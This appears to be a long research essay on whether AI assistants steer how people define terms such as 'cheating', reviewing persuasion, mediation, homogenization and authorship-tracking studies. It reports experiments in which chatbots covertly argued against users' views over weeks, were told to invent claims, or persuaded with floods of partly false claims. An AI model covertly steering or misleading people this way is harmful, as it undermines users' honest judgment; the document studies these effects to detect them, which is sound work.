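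The number of checkable claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that added claims also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of claims were rated accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts and evidence. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made chatbots more persuasive, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

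Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in three countries in which chatbots argued for rival candidates and moved potential voters toward the one they liked less. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that American voters shifted nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A commentary it quotes warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful, because they have more information about some things than others. An assistant might likewise argue better for a definition that its training data covers at length than for one it barely covers.

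### Faster than a debating champion

The chair's colleagues argue for definitions too, so it matters whether chatbots are better at it than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

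Quantity seems to explain most of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a reader given 37 claims would have about 23 seconds to check each one.

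People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The board can't count on this fading to protect its policy, though. If it votes the day after the chair's conversation, the definition will still be in force after she has stopped believing in it.

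### Open argument against quiet suggestion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open and hidden persuasion. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single conversation afterwards with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

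A single open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1 point, a shift that could have been chance.

People saw much more intent to persuade in the open conversation than in a neutral chat, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations. It still persuaded them, so recognizing the intent evidently doesn't prevent persuasion.

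The result is less reassuring about hidden influence than it looks. Only 3.4 percent of conversations gave the chatbot an opening, and four in ten people in its group never saw basic income mentioned. The chair has already raised the subject of cheating, so her assistant doesn't need to wait for an opening. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. The hidden campaign's effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey, though these people were not a random group.

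A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to a drafting session. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to give either a balanced view or a more positive one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. The autocomplete experiments also had people work on the topic itself, and the autocomplete suggestions moved opinions about as far as open argument did here. So quiet suggestion seems weak mainly when the topic rarely comes up.

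### From policies to cases

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured judgments of particular acts. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For four others, they chatted with a neutral chatbot about nonmoral topics instead. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below.

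Ratings moved in the intended direction for both the stricter and the more lenient arguments. Among the 26 people in the analysis of stricter judgments, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. For lenient arguments, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the control acts hardly changed.

Some of this could have happened without persuasion. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing twice, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Ratings of the control acts stayed stable, but they averaged 5.4, already near the middle, so they don't rule this out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but the study is small, so someone should repeat it with chatbots that argue in a random direction.

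The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. If "cheating" works the same way, an assistant might persuade the chair to call a student's homework cheating without persuading her that the student deserves a suspension. The difference would matter little if the policy set the same penalty for all cheating.

### Teaching people that birds are dinosaurs

Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tried to change people's concepts with short texts instead of a chatbot. They wanted people to adopt the experts' concepts of planet, which excludes Pluto, and dinosaur, which includes birds. Participants read either about 200 words of explanation or a longer version with pictures. In both, Landes and Reuter argued openly for the experts' concepts, giving reasons and appealing to scientific authority by quoting sources such as NASA and *Scientific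 American*.

If the researchers had asked about Pluto straight away, people would have known what answer they wanted. They therefore posted a second survey from a different account, with a different design and filler questions, and invited the same people to take it. The median gap was about five hours. The analysis compared 548 people who had read a text with 361 who hadn't, using three kinds of question:

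- Sorting: people chose which of four pictured things were planets or dinosaurs, with Pluto or a seagull among them.
- Completion: people finished the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ..."
- Features: people listed three characteristics that came to mind.

Sorting changed substantially for both "planet" and "dinosaur", whichever text people had read. The other two measures changed only for "planet", where the share of answers that conflicted with the experts' concept fell by around 20 percentage points. People who had just learned that birds are dinosaurs were about as likely as anyone else to say that dinosaurs are extinct.

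Critics could say that people had only learned how scientists classify things, and Landes and Reuter accept that this may explain the sorting results. People may also have ended up with two concepts, one scientific and one everyday, much as they know that a tomato is technically a fruit but wouldn't put it in a fruit salad. The answers about Pluto are harder to explain this way, since nobody had asked whether it was a planet.

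The new definition of "planet" may have been easier to accept because it was already familiar. In a follow-up with 180 people, 49 percent agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16 percent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. People also thought Pluto resembles a typical planet much more than an eagle resembles a typical dinosaur.

For the school board, this suggests that a good argument could quickly change which students a teacher calls cheats when someone asks her directly, but it might not change what she thinks of when she suspects a student. The analogy is loose, because astronomers have an authority over what counts as a planet that nobody has over what counts as cheating. The gap of a few hours is also too short to show much about what people will think next term.

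Changing someone's concept might affect more than their survey answers. *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to tasks meant to encourage a narrow or a broad concept of trauma, then showed them a disturbing film clip. People with broader beliefs about trauma had more intense negative emotions and more often called watching the clip a personal trauma. This link alone doesn't show that the concept caused the reaction, because people who are easily upset may also favor a broad concept.

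### Is open argument safer?

Open argument has an advantage because the chair can ask the assistant to defend a claim, ask for the case for the other side, or show the whole exchange to her colleagues. She can't do this with a consideration that the assistant silently left out. Arguments about definitions may also depend less on statistics than arguments about taxes or immigration. Facts about translation software don't settle whether the student who writes in Spanish is cheating, so a long list of them might impress the chair less.

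But she can only answer the claims she has time to think about. In one reply, an assistant could tell her that most universities define cheating by disclosure, that students who disclose learn more, and that stricter rules penalize second-language writers. Each claim is relevant, and she could look it up, but she probably won't.

Whether this amounts to steering depends on why extra claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or people may take the list's length as a sign of a strong case. The chair has learned something if the list showed her the one consideration that matters to her and it is true, but she has been steered if the list's length persuaded her, even though she could read everything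 in it.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on definitions could give each teacher one of three chatbots. One would argue that cheating means deceiving the teacher, another would argue that it means avoiding the work, and the third would present both cases at equal length. In each group, the chatbot would run at full speed for half the teachers and be slowed to a debater's pace for the other half.

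A few weeks later, the teachers would take a seemingly unrelated survey, as in the planet study. They would sort new homework examples as cheating or not, list what comes to mind about cheating, and choose penalties for homework described without the word "cheating". If the two one-sided groups sorted the homework differently, the chatbots would have argued people into different definitions. If they also chose different penalties, their views of what deserves blame would have changed too. If only the sorting differed, a policy with fixed penalties based on either definition could punish students whom the teachers themselves wouldn't have punished.

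The two one-sided groups would then read each other's case and sort the homework again, to show whether reading the other side undoes the effect. A larger effect at full speed would suggest that quantity matters for definitions as it does for policies.

The experiment would need about 770 teachers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect that remains after a month. This assumes that a conversation moves teachers by 0.36 standard deviations and that 40 percent of the shift lasts a month, leaving an effect of 0.144 standard deviations. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb of 16/*d*² people per group for an effect of size *d*. Having each teacher sort several dozen pieces of homework would make the measurements less noisy and reduce the number of teachers needed.

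## Does an assistant help a group agree, or supply the agreement?

The five members of a school board may ask an assistant to find a definition of cheating they can all accept, because their homework policy needs the whole board's support. Experiments suggest that AI mediators can help people agree about public policies, but no group in those experiments had to define anything. Even if all five members accept a definition, it is hard to tell whether they share a concept or have only accepted the same suggestion.

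### Arguing over a word without mentioning it

One board member says that the student who translates her essay is cheating, and another says she isn't. They agree about what she did, what the software did and what the teacher had allowed. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that two people like this can genuinely disagree even if they mean different things by the word. Each uses "cheating" to recommend a way of using the word. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how people should use a word in which they use the word instead of discussing it.

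The examples in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023) include disputes over whether a horse can be an "athlete" and whether waterboarding is "torture". Sometimes both sides accept the word's general meaning and differ only over a threshold, as when two people argue about whether an office is "cold". In other cases they differ over the meaning itself, as when people argue about what counts as a "sandwich". The board could have either problem. Its members might agree that cheating means getting unfair help but differ over how much help is unfair, or one might think it means deceiving the teacher while another thinks it means avoiding the work.

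Plunkett and Sundell separate these disputes from disputes about how people actually use a word. An assistant can easily confuse the two. If the chair asks whether translation is cheating and the assistant replies that most school policies say it is, the assistant has described how other people use the word, and the board still has to decide for itself.

Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two board members might agree to call translation cheating and still argue about whether to punish it. Two others might argue about the word only because they want a tidy policy, with nothing they value at stake. So agreeing on a definition may not resolve what the board cares about.

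Groups still have a practical reason to want a shared definition. Rast's *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement* describes a "core meaning", the lowest common denominator between speakers, which rests mainly on their need to coordinate behavior. Two teachers with quite different theories of cheating can still coordinate as long as they would report the same students. So the board needs agreement about cases. A definition built on "substantial assistance" could win every vote and still leave each teacher applying a different rule. Most experiments on AI mediators wouldn't detect this difference, because they measure whether people endorse a text or take the same side.

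### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another, and the process went like this:

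1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose among them by a simulated ranked-choice election.
4. The members ranked the leading drafts themselves, then privately criticized the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, the members ranked those, and each member chose between the original winner and the revised one.

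To compare the machine with people, the researchers chose one member from each of 75 groups to be a mediator, gave them some training, and offered a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and they had no critique stage to help them improve their statements. The critiques seem to have mattered, since members of other groups preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

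The process also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change in other groups, where members only read and rated one another's opinions.

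So the group statement had an effect that hearing from colleagues didn't, but it may not have to come from an AI system. In an exploratory analysis, groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged by a similar amount. A school board might get much of the benefit by having everyone write privately to one colleague, who drafts a definition for them to criticize.

The machine's statements also represented minorities reasonably well. The researchers converted each text to numbers, placed it on a line between the two sides of a question, and estimated how much weight a group statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is encouraging for a lone dissenter, but a line between two sides has no place for a board member who thinks the policy shouldn't use the word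 "cheating" at all.

The most important result on steering comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. This could be because people who think carefully about prisons tend to reach that view, or because every group had the same mediator.

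Tessler and colleagues checked whether more people moved toward a side when more of the machine's statements favored it, and found no significant link. That counts against a simple bias, but the estimate was imprecise and in the direction of a link. They also measured only which side a statement took, so they could have missed any influence from which considerations it put first.

### Helping with the discussion

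Later experiments have mostly tested assistants that join a live chat. The strongest evidence that they help comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some facts that everyone knew and some that nobody else had, and each person's facts favored a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

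The assistant summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Without the assistant, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 when it wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately. The assistant had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't have supplied the answer. When it addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

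An assistant should help a group agree in this way, and a board could benefit from it too. The member who has taught second-language students knows things about translation that the others don't, but she may be quiet. Córdova and colleagues say it is still unknown, though, whether such an assistant helps when there is no right answer.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase consensus, perhaps because the groups already agreed closely without them, but the facilitators did change some of the decisions. In the larger experiment, the average share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one kind of facilitator than with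 none, and 3.8 points lower with another.

Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by restating them. If so, a facilitator could steer a group without favoring any charity, just by repeating what one member had said. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but it didn't make turn-taking more equal. The board's satisfaction with its assistant would therefore be poor evidence that everyone had a say.

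Only one of these studies looked for differences in meaning. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Spritz, a chat assistant that looks for people using the same term in different senses. When it flags a case, it asks each member privately what they mean, then posts an anonymous summary for the group. That would suit the board well. But the study tested Spritz on only 12 students, who were role-playing a scripted argument over a budget, and analyzed what they said about it afterward instead of their conversations, so we don't know whether it found real differences in meaning or helped anyone resolve them.

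### What the critics say

A vote can only choose among the drafts it is given. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the original Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for making its drafts diverse, beyond excluding exact duplicates. If every draft defined cheating in terms of copying, even a perfectly fair vote would produce a definition in terms of copying. They also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might yield short, bland statements. Blandness would be worse in a definition than in an opinion, because teachers have to apply the definition.

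Minorities may also do less well with other systems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who said they held a minority view than of everyone else. The Habermas Machine worked with much smaller groups and let people criticize its drafts, which may explain the difference. A chair who pastes her colleagues' emails into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a compromise has neither the Habermas Machine's simulated election nor its critique stage.

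Other critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at it. The objection has some force for definitions. Arguing about the student who writes in Spanish may be how board members work out what they mean by cheating, and they could miss that if a mediator finds acceptable wording in seconds. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that goes further by having AI representatives deliberate for people, since reading and writing take so much human attention. That may suit a large public consultation, but a board that let AI argue for it would still have to learn how to apply the result.

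### Five votes for "cheating"

Suppose translation is a borderline case, and each of the five board members, judging alone, would call it cheating with probability 0.5. All five would do so with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Now suppose an assistant suggests "cheating", and each member follows the suggestion with probability 0.8 and otherwise judges alone. Each member then says "cheating" with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. All five say it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, even though nobody's own judgment of the case has changed.

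With the suggestion, a unanimous vote gives the chair little reason to think the case was clear. In a clear case, each member would call it cheating 90 percent of the time when judging alone. Without a suggestion, all five would do so 59 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the borderline case. A unanimous vote is therefore 19 times as likely for the clear case, which makes it strong evidence. With the suggestion, each member calls the clear case cheating 98 percent of the time, and all five do so about 90 percent of the time. A unanimous vote is then only about 1.5 times as likely for the clear case as for the borderline one.

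These numbers are invented, but in the labeling experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, people also agreed unanimously with GPT-4's suggestions much more often when they had seen them. A forceful colleague who speaks first could have the same effect on a board, so the problem isn't unique to AI, but one model can advise thousands of boards.

Imagine 100 boards of five that face the same borderline case and decide by majority. The table uses the same probabilities as before.

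| What the boards see | Boards that are unanimous | Boards that vote for "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 6 | 50 |
| "Cheating" for half of them, "not cheating" for the rest | 59 | 50 |
| "Cheating" for all of them | 59 | 99 |

The members of any one board can't tell whether they are in the second row or the third, because their board is equally likely to be unanimous in both. The harm comes when boards look to one another for confirmation. In the third row, a new board that checked what others had done would find 99 precedents on one side and might reasonably think the question was settled, even though nearly all of those precedents would trace back to a single suggestion.

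Using different assistants would help only if they leaned differently, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies often lean the same way. A small decision by one company can also affect everyone who uses its product. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts, and found that it favored the pro-life side on posts about abortion. They traced the bias to one component of the prompt that X gives the model.

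### Do people who share a model become more alike?

Writing style clearly converges. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers had one model rewrite academic abstracts, which weakened the traces of the writers' native languages. This effect was larger than the change they observed between abstracts from before and after language models came into use. They call the rewriting effect an upper bound because real authors use assistants more selectively. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites work on Reddit that links language model use to less variation in style, including in the markers that used to reveal a writer's personality or background.

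People can start to write alike without coming to share the same concepts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more uniform without changing its core content. Similarly, a hundred boards could adopt policies that are worded alike but punish different students.

There is also evidence that AI use can help individuals while narrowing the range of ideas in a group. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study in which AI use raised individual scientists' output and citations but narrowed the range of topics that scientists as a whole studied. In an earlier experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. In another, people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the ideas varied less across the group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports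 the explanation given for this, that the model proposed similar ideas to different users. If a model proposed similar counterexamples to different boards, they would all repair their definitions in the same places.

The best evidence on vocabulary comes from teams. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 20 teams solve a puzzle with unfamiliar symbols while a voice assistant gave recorded hints. The assistant might say "gems" where a team had been saying "diamonds". After a hint, teams used the assistant's term for a larger share of their references to the puzzle's main objects, an increase of about six percentage points after allowing for how their other terms changed over the same period. In a second experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. In a later conversation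 with an interviewer, without the assistant, people still used slightly more of their own version's words.

These effects are small, and adopting a name isn't the same as adopting a concept. In the puzzle, "gems" and "diamonds" referred to the same objects. "Unauthorized help" and "dishonest work" cover different sets of students, so borrowing one of those phrases could matter more. None of these studies measured whether people who shared an assistant came to apply a word to the same cases.

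### A shared meaning or a shared default?

Some people would welcome a single definition of cheating, wherever it came from. Students who change schools would know what to expect, and colleges would know what a disciplinary record meant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off, in which sharing an assistant may make each person easier to understand but the population's language less diverse.

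This is a good reply when any common answer would do, as with date formats. It is weaker when some answers are unfair. If half the boards punish translation and half don't, people can compare the results, and a student who thinks the rule is unjust can point to a nearby district without it. If 99 boards punish translation because of one suggestion and the suggestion is wrong, it would harm students nearly everywhere, and there would be little experience of the alternative to learn from.

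A default is an answer people give because someone put it in front of them. A board can reasonably adopt one on purpose, for example if it has no view on translation and decides to follow its neighbors. A default becomes a problem when members mistake it for a meaning they share. They could check whether they share one by separately sorting some new homework without the assistant. If they disagree about a student who borrows a thesis but writes every sentence herself, they had agreed only on the wording.

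Even if the board members sort the homework alike, the assistant may have taught them to, just as people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment learned a classifier's bias and applied it to new faces. To tell whether the agreement depended on the assistant's suggestion, we would need to start some boards with the wide draft and others with the narrow one. If they all ended up punishing the same students, discussion probably produced the agreement. But if each board unanimously chose whichever draft it saw first, the assistant supplied it.

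## How to tell whether a definition was steered

To check whether an assistant steered its definition of cheating, a school board could have several people write definitions with different assistants or with none, then compare how those definitions sort the same cases. Asking the chair who drafted the definition isn't enough, because people often forget which ideas came from an assistant and can't remember what they would have written without one. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for definitions, but researchers have tried most of its parts on essays, labels and opinions.

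### Why asking the author is not enough

In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants listed ideas of a few words each and then wrote a sentence about each one, using a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI.

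| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | People who got the idea's source right |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% |

People who had put an AI idea into their own words usually claimed it as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than chance. A chair who likes an assistant's suggestion and rewrites it could make the same mistake. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. They had each produced 40 ideas in little more than an hour, on problems they had no stake in, so the chair would probably remember her own definition better. But her colleagues may not ask about it until months later, when a parent complains.

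A user who remembered the session perfectly would know what the assistant suggested, but not what she would have written otherwise. Her sense of whether it influenced her doesn't help much either, since most people in the Cornell experiments denied any influence. People do notice a little. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot was covertly arguing with them rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people with an ordinary chatbot rated theirs. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 53 percent of the time, so one user's impression is almost no evidence of whether she was steered.

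### Comparing finished definitions

The comparison needs a group of authors, such as teachers, and a set of cases that no assistant sees:

1. Collect 40 descriptions of real homework and hold them out.
2. Have each teacher write a definition of cheating alone and sort the 40 cases with it.
3. Randomly give each teacher assistant A, assistant B or no assistant. A and B should lean differently. Everyone revises their definition for the same length of time, and the researchers log everything the assistants show.
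4. Have each teacher sort the cases again with the finished definition. Other people, who don't know how anyone wrote the definitions, also sort the cases from the wording alone.
5. A week later, have the teachers sort the cases once more. Then show them the cases and reasons that the other assistant raised, and let them change their definitions.

Sorting the cases in step 2 may itself give teachers new ideas. The teachers with no assistant sort them too, so any change in their answers reflects the effect of practice and second thoughts. Each teacher should be in only one group, as when Schroeder and colleagues tested suggested labels. They also repeated part of their experiment with another model and another set of conversations, to check that the effect wasn't limited to the first model and conversations.

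In step 4, the teacher's own sorting shows what she now means by the definition, and the outsiders' sorting shows what her wording means to others. These meanings can differ. For example, if the teacher keeps the phrase "substantial assistance" throughout but starts to read it as the assistant does, only her own sorting would change.

Having a language model do the outsiders' job would save time, but the model might not follow the definitions it is given. In the 2026 audit *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, researchers had models label political texts after reassigning the definitions to different labels. The models rarely followed the new definitions. The audit used open models and swapped existing categories, so it doesn't show how a leading model would handle a slightly different definition of cheating. But a model that relied on its existing associations with the word would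 sort the cases the same way for every teacher, hiding any real difference between their definitions.

One check is to give the model the word without the definition, as *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) did to find a model's default reading of a term. If the model sorts the cases the same way with and without a teacher's definition, even where the definition should change the result, it probably isn't using the definition. Many researchers never supply a definition. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published work, lists 29 labeling tasks in 13 papers that identified the concept by only a word or short phrase, so the labels depended on the model's own reading of the term.

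### Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose the finished definitions classify an average of 26 of the 40 cases as cheating in group A, 19 in group B, and 20 in the group with no assistant. Groups A and B differ by seven cases, or 17.5 percentage points. Group A's average is six cases above that of the unassisted teachers and group B's is only one below, so assistant A seems to have caused most of the difference.

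But teachers differ anyway, and the stricter ones might have landed in group A by chance. If the assistants made no difference, each teacher would have had the same count in either group. To check whether chance could explain the result, we can therefore reassign the counts to the groups at random and see how often a gap of seven or more appears between the averages. With five teachers in each group, there are 252 ways to divide the ten counts. The table shows two possible sets of results, both with averages of 26 and 19.

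| Counts in group A | Counts in group B | Deals with a gap of at least seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 28, 26, 24, 22 | 25, 21, 19, 17, 13 | 8 of 252 (3%) |
| 38, 33, 26, 19, 14 | 34, 25, 19, 12, 5 | 82 of 252 (33%) |

In the first row, chance would rarely produce a gap this large in either direction. In the second row, teachers disagree so much that chance would produce one about a third of the time, so we learn little from the result. With more teachers, there are too many deals to list, so a computer tries several thousand at random.

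We have to reshuffle teachers rather than individual verdicts. Each group gives 200 verdicts, and treating them as independent would put the chance of such a gap below one in 2,000 for both rows. That would be badly wrong for the second row, because a strict teacher is strict about many cases at once. The method also requires assigning teachers to assistants at random. If teachers had picked their own assistants, strict ones might have preferred A.

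Groups can also differ when their averages are equal. One group might define cheating as deceiving the teacher and another as avoiding the work, and both might count 20 cases as cheating, but not the same 20. To catch this, we can count the cases on which each pair of teachers disagrees. If teachers in different groups disagree on an average of 14 cases and teachers in the same group on about six, the assistants probably made the definitions differ. The same reshuffling shows whether chance could explain the gap.

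The last step of the procedure helps distinguish steering from learning. Suppose group A still averages 25 after a week. If its teachers then read what assistant B raised and drop to 20, they had held the wider definition because of what assistant A chose to show them. If they stay at 25 and can explain why the extra students are cheating, they probably learned something from assistant A. Group B could also rise to 25 after reading assistant A's cases, which would mean that assistant B had left out something its teachers cared about.

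### Records and replays

The log in step 3 matters because a finished text doesn't show how someone made it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanly* that a detector can't reliably tell a human draft polished by an AI from an AI draft polished by a human. Their writing platform, also called Humanly, records typing, pasting and each use of a built-in assistant, and lets other people replay the session. It also issues a digitally signed certificate, so readers can check whether anyone has since altered the signed parts. Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity keep similar records, without the signature.

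The record for a definition should show more than who typed what. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) argues that a label of "human" or "AI" is too crude for a passage that someone has proofread, revised and rewritten with an assistant. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) suggests describing how each piece of text was generated, evaluated and controlled, among other things. Suppose the chair compares five clauses from an assistant, tests them on cases from her own school and keeps one. The assistant generated the clause, but she evaluated it, and labeling it only "AI" would leave that out.

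To study steering, researchers also need the suggestions that people rejected, the counterexamples they saw and the order in which they saw them. Such records have gaps; Humanly, for example, can log that a writer left the workspace but not what she read elsewhere. In a small survey by Zhu and colleagues, some writers were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. People may also choose more carefully than usual when they know that someone will review their choices.

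A replay can remind people of things they would otherwise forget. In the replay interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one writer said, "I probably would've given a different reason". Another said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the assistant. These answers are more useful than a general denial or admission because each is about a particular moment, so it can be checked against the log to see whether the suggestion came first. They are still guesses about what would have happened without the suggestion. Even after seeing the replay, one participant denied any influence because they had turned down some of the suggestions.

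Researchers can also replay a conversation to a different assistant. Before their experiment began, Velez and colleagues fed people's earlier messages to the covertly persuasive chatbot and counted how often it would have raised universal basic income. These counts predicted exposure fairly well. People in the top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But they were no more persuaded, so a replay that predicts what an assistant will show someone doesn't necessarily predict the effect on their views.

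The board could try this with little effort by giving the chair's messages to a second assistant and listing the cases it raises that the first one didn't. The replay would become less realistic as it went on, because her later messages were replies to the first assistant.

### When there is only one definition

Usually nobody has run an experiment or kept a log, and the board has only the finished definition. Suppose it contains a clause saying that a student cheats only if she hides the AI tool's part in the work. To estimate whether the clause came from the assistant, someone could ask the assistant for 100 definitions, using the chair's original request, and collect 100 definitions from people who wrote without AI. If the clause appears in 70 of the assistant's drafts and 10 of the human ones, it is seven times as common in the assistant's drafts. This is the likelihood ratio, and it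 tells us how much to change our minds:

odds after seeing the clause = odds before × likelihood ratio

If we initially thought this part of the definition was equally likely to have come from the assistant or the chair, the odds that it came from the assistant were 1 to 1. The clause raises them to 7 to 1, a probability of 7/8, or 87.5 percent. If the chair had used the assistant mainly for spelling, we might have started at 1 to 4, and the clause would raise the odds to 7 to 4, a probability of 7/11, or about 64 percent. The clause is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the conclusion depends a lot on what we already knew about how the chair worked.

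Drafts will word the same clause differently, so someone has to decide which wordings count as the same. *The Counterexample Game* used a model to list the separate conditions in its definitions of each concept, usually 12 to 16, and then mark which definitions contained each one. For lying, the conditions included an intent to deceive. A similar list would work for cheating, though a person should check some of the model's marks.

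The sum is easy to do and easy to get wrong:

- Small samples make the ratio uncertain. Ten out of 100 human drafts is compatible with a true rate of about 17 percent, which would lower the ratio to about 4.
- Related clauses don't count twice. Two unrelated clauses with a ratio of 7 each would give 49 to 1 at even prior odds. But if the second clause nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost nothing, and the odds stay close to 7 to 1.
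- Picking the most suspicious of 15 clauses after reading the definition exaggerates the evidence, so it is better to choose the clauses beforehand.
- The human drafts have to be recent. Policies from before chatbots rarely mention AI tools, which would make almost any clause about them look like an assistant's.

The method also gets weaker as assistants influence how people write. If half of unaided human drafts contain the clause because people have read many AI-written policies, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, and prior odds of 1 to 1 give a posterior probability of only 58 percent.

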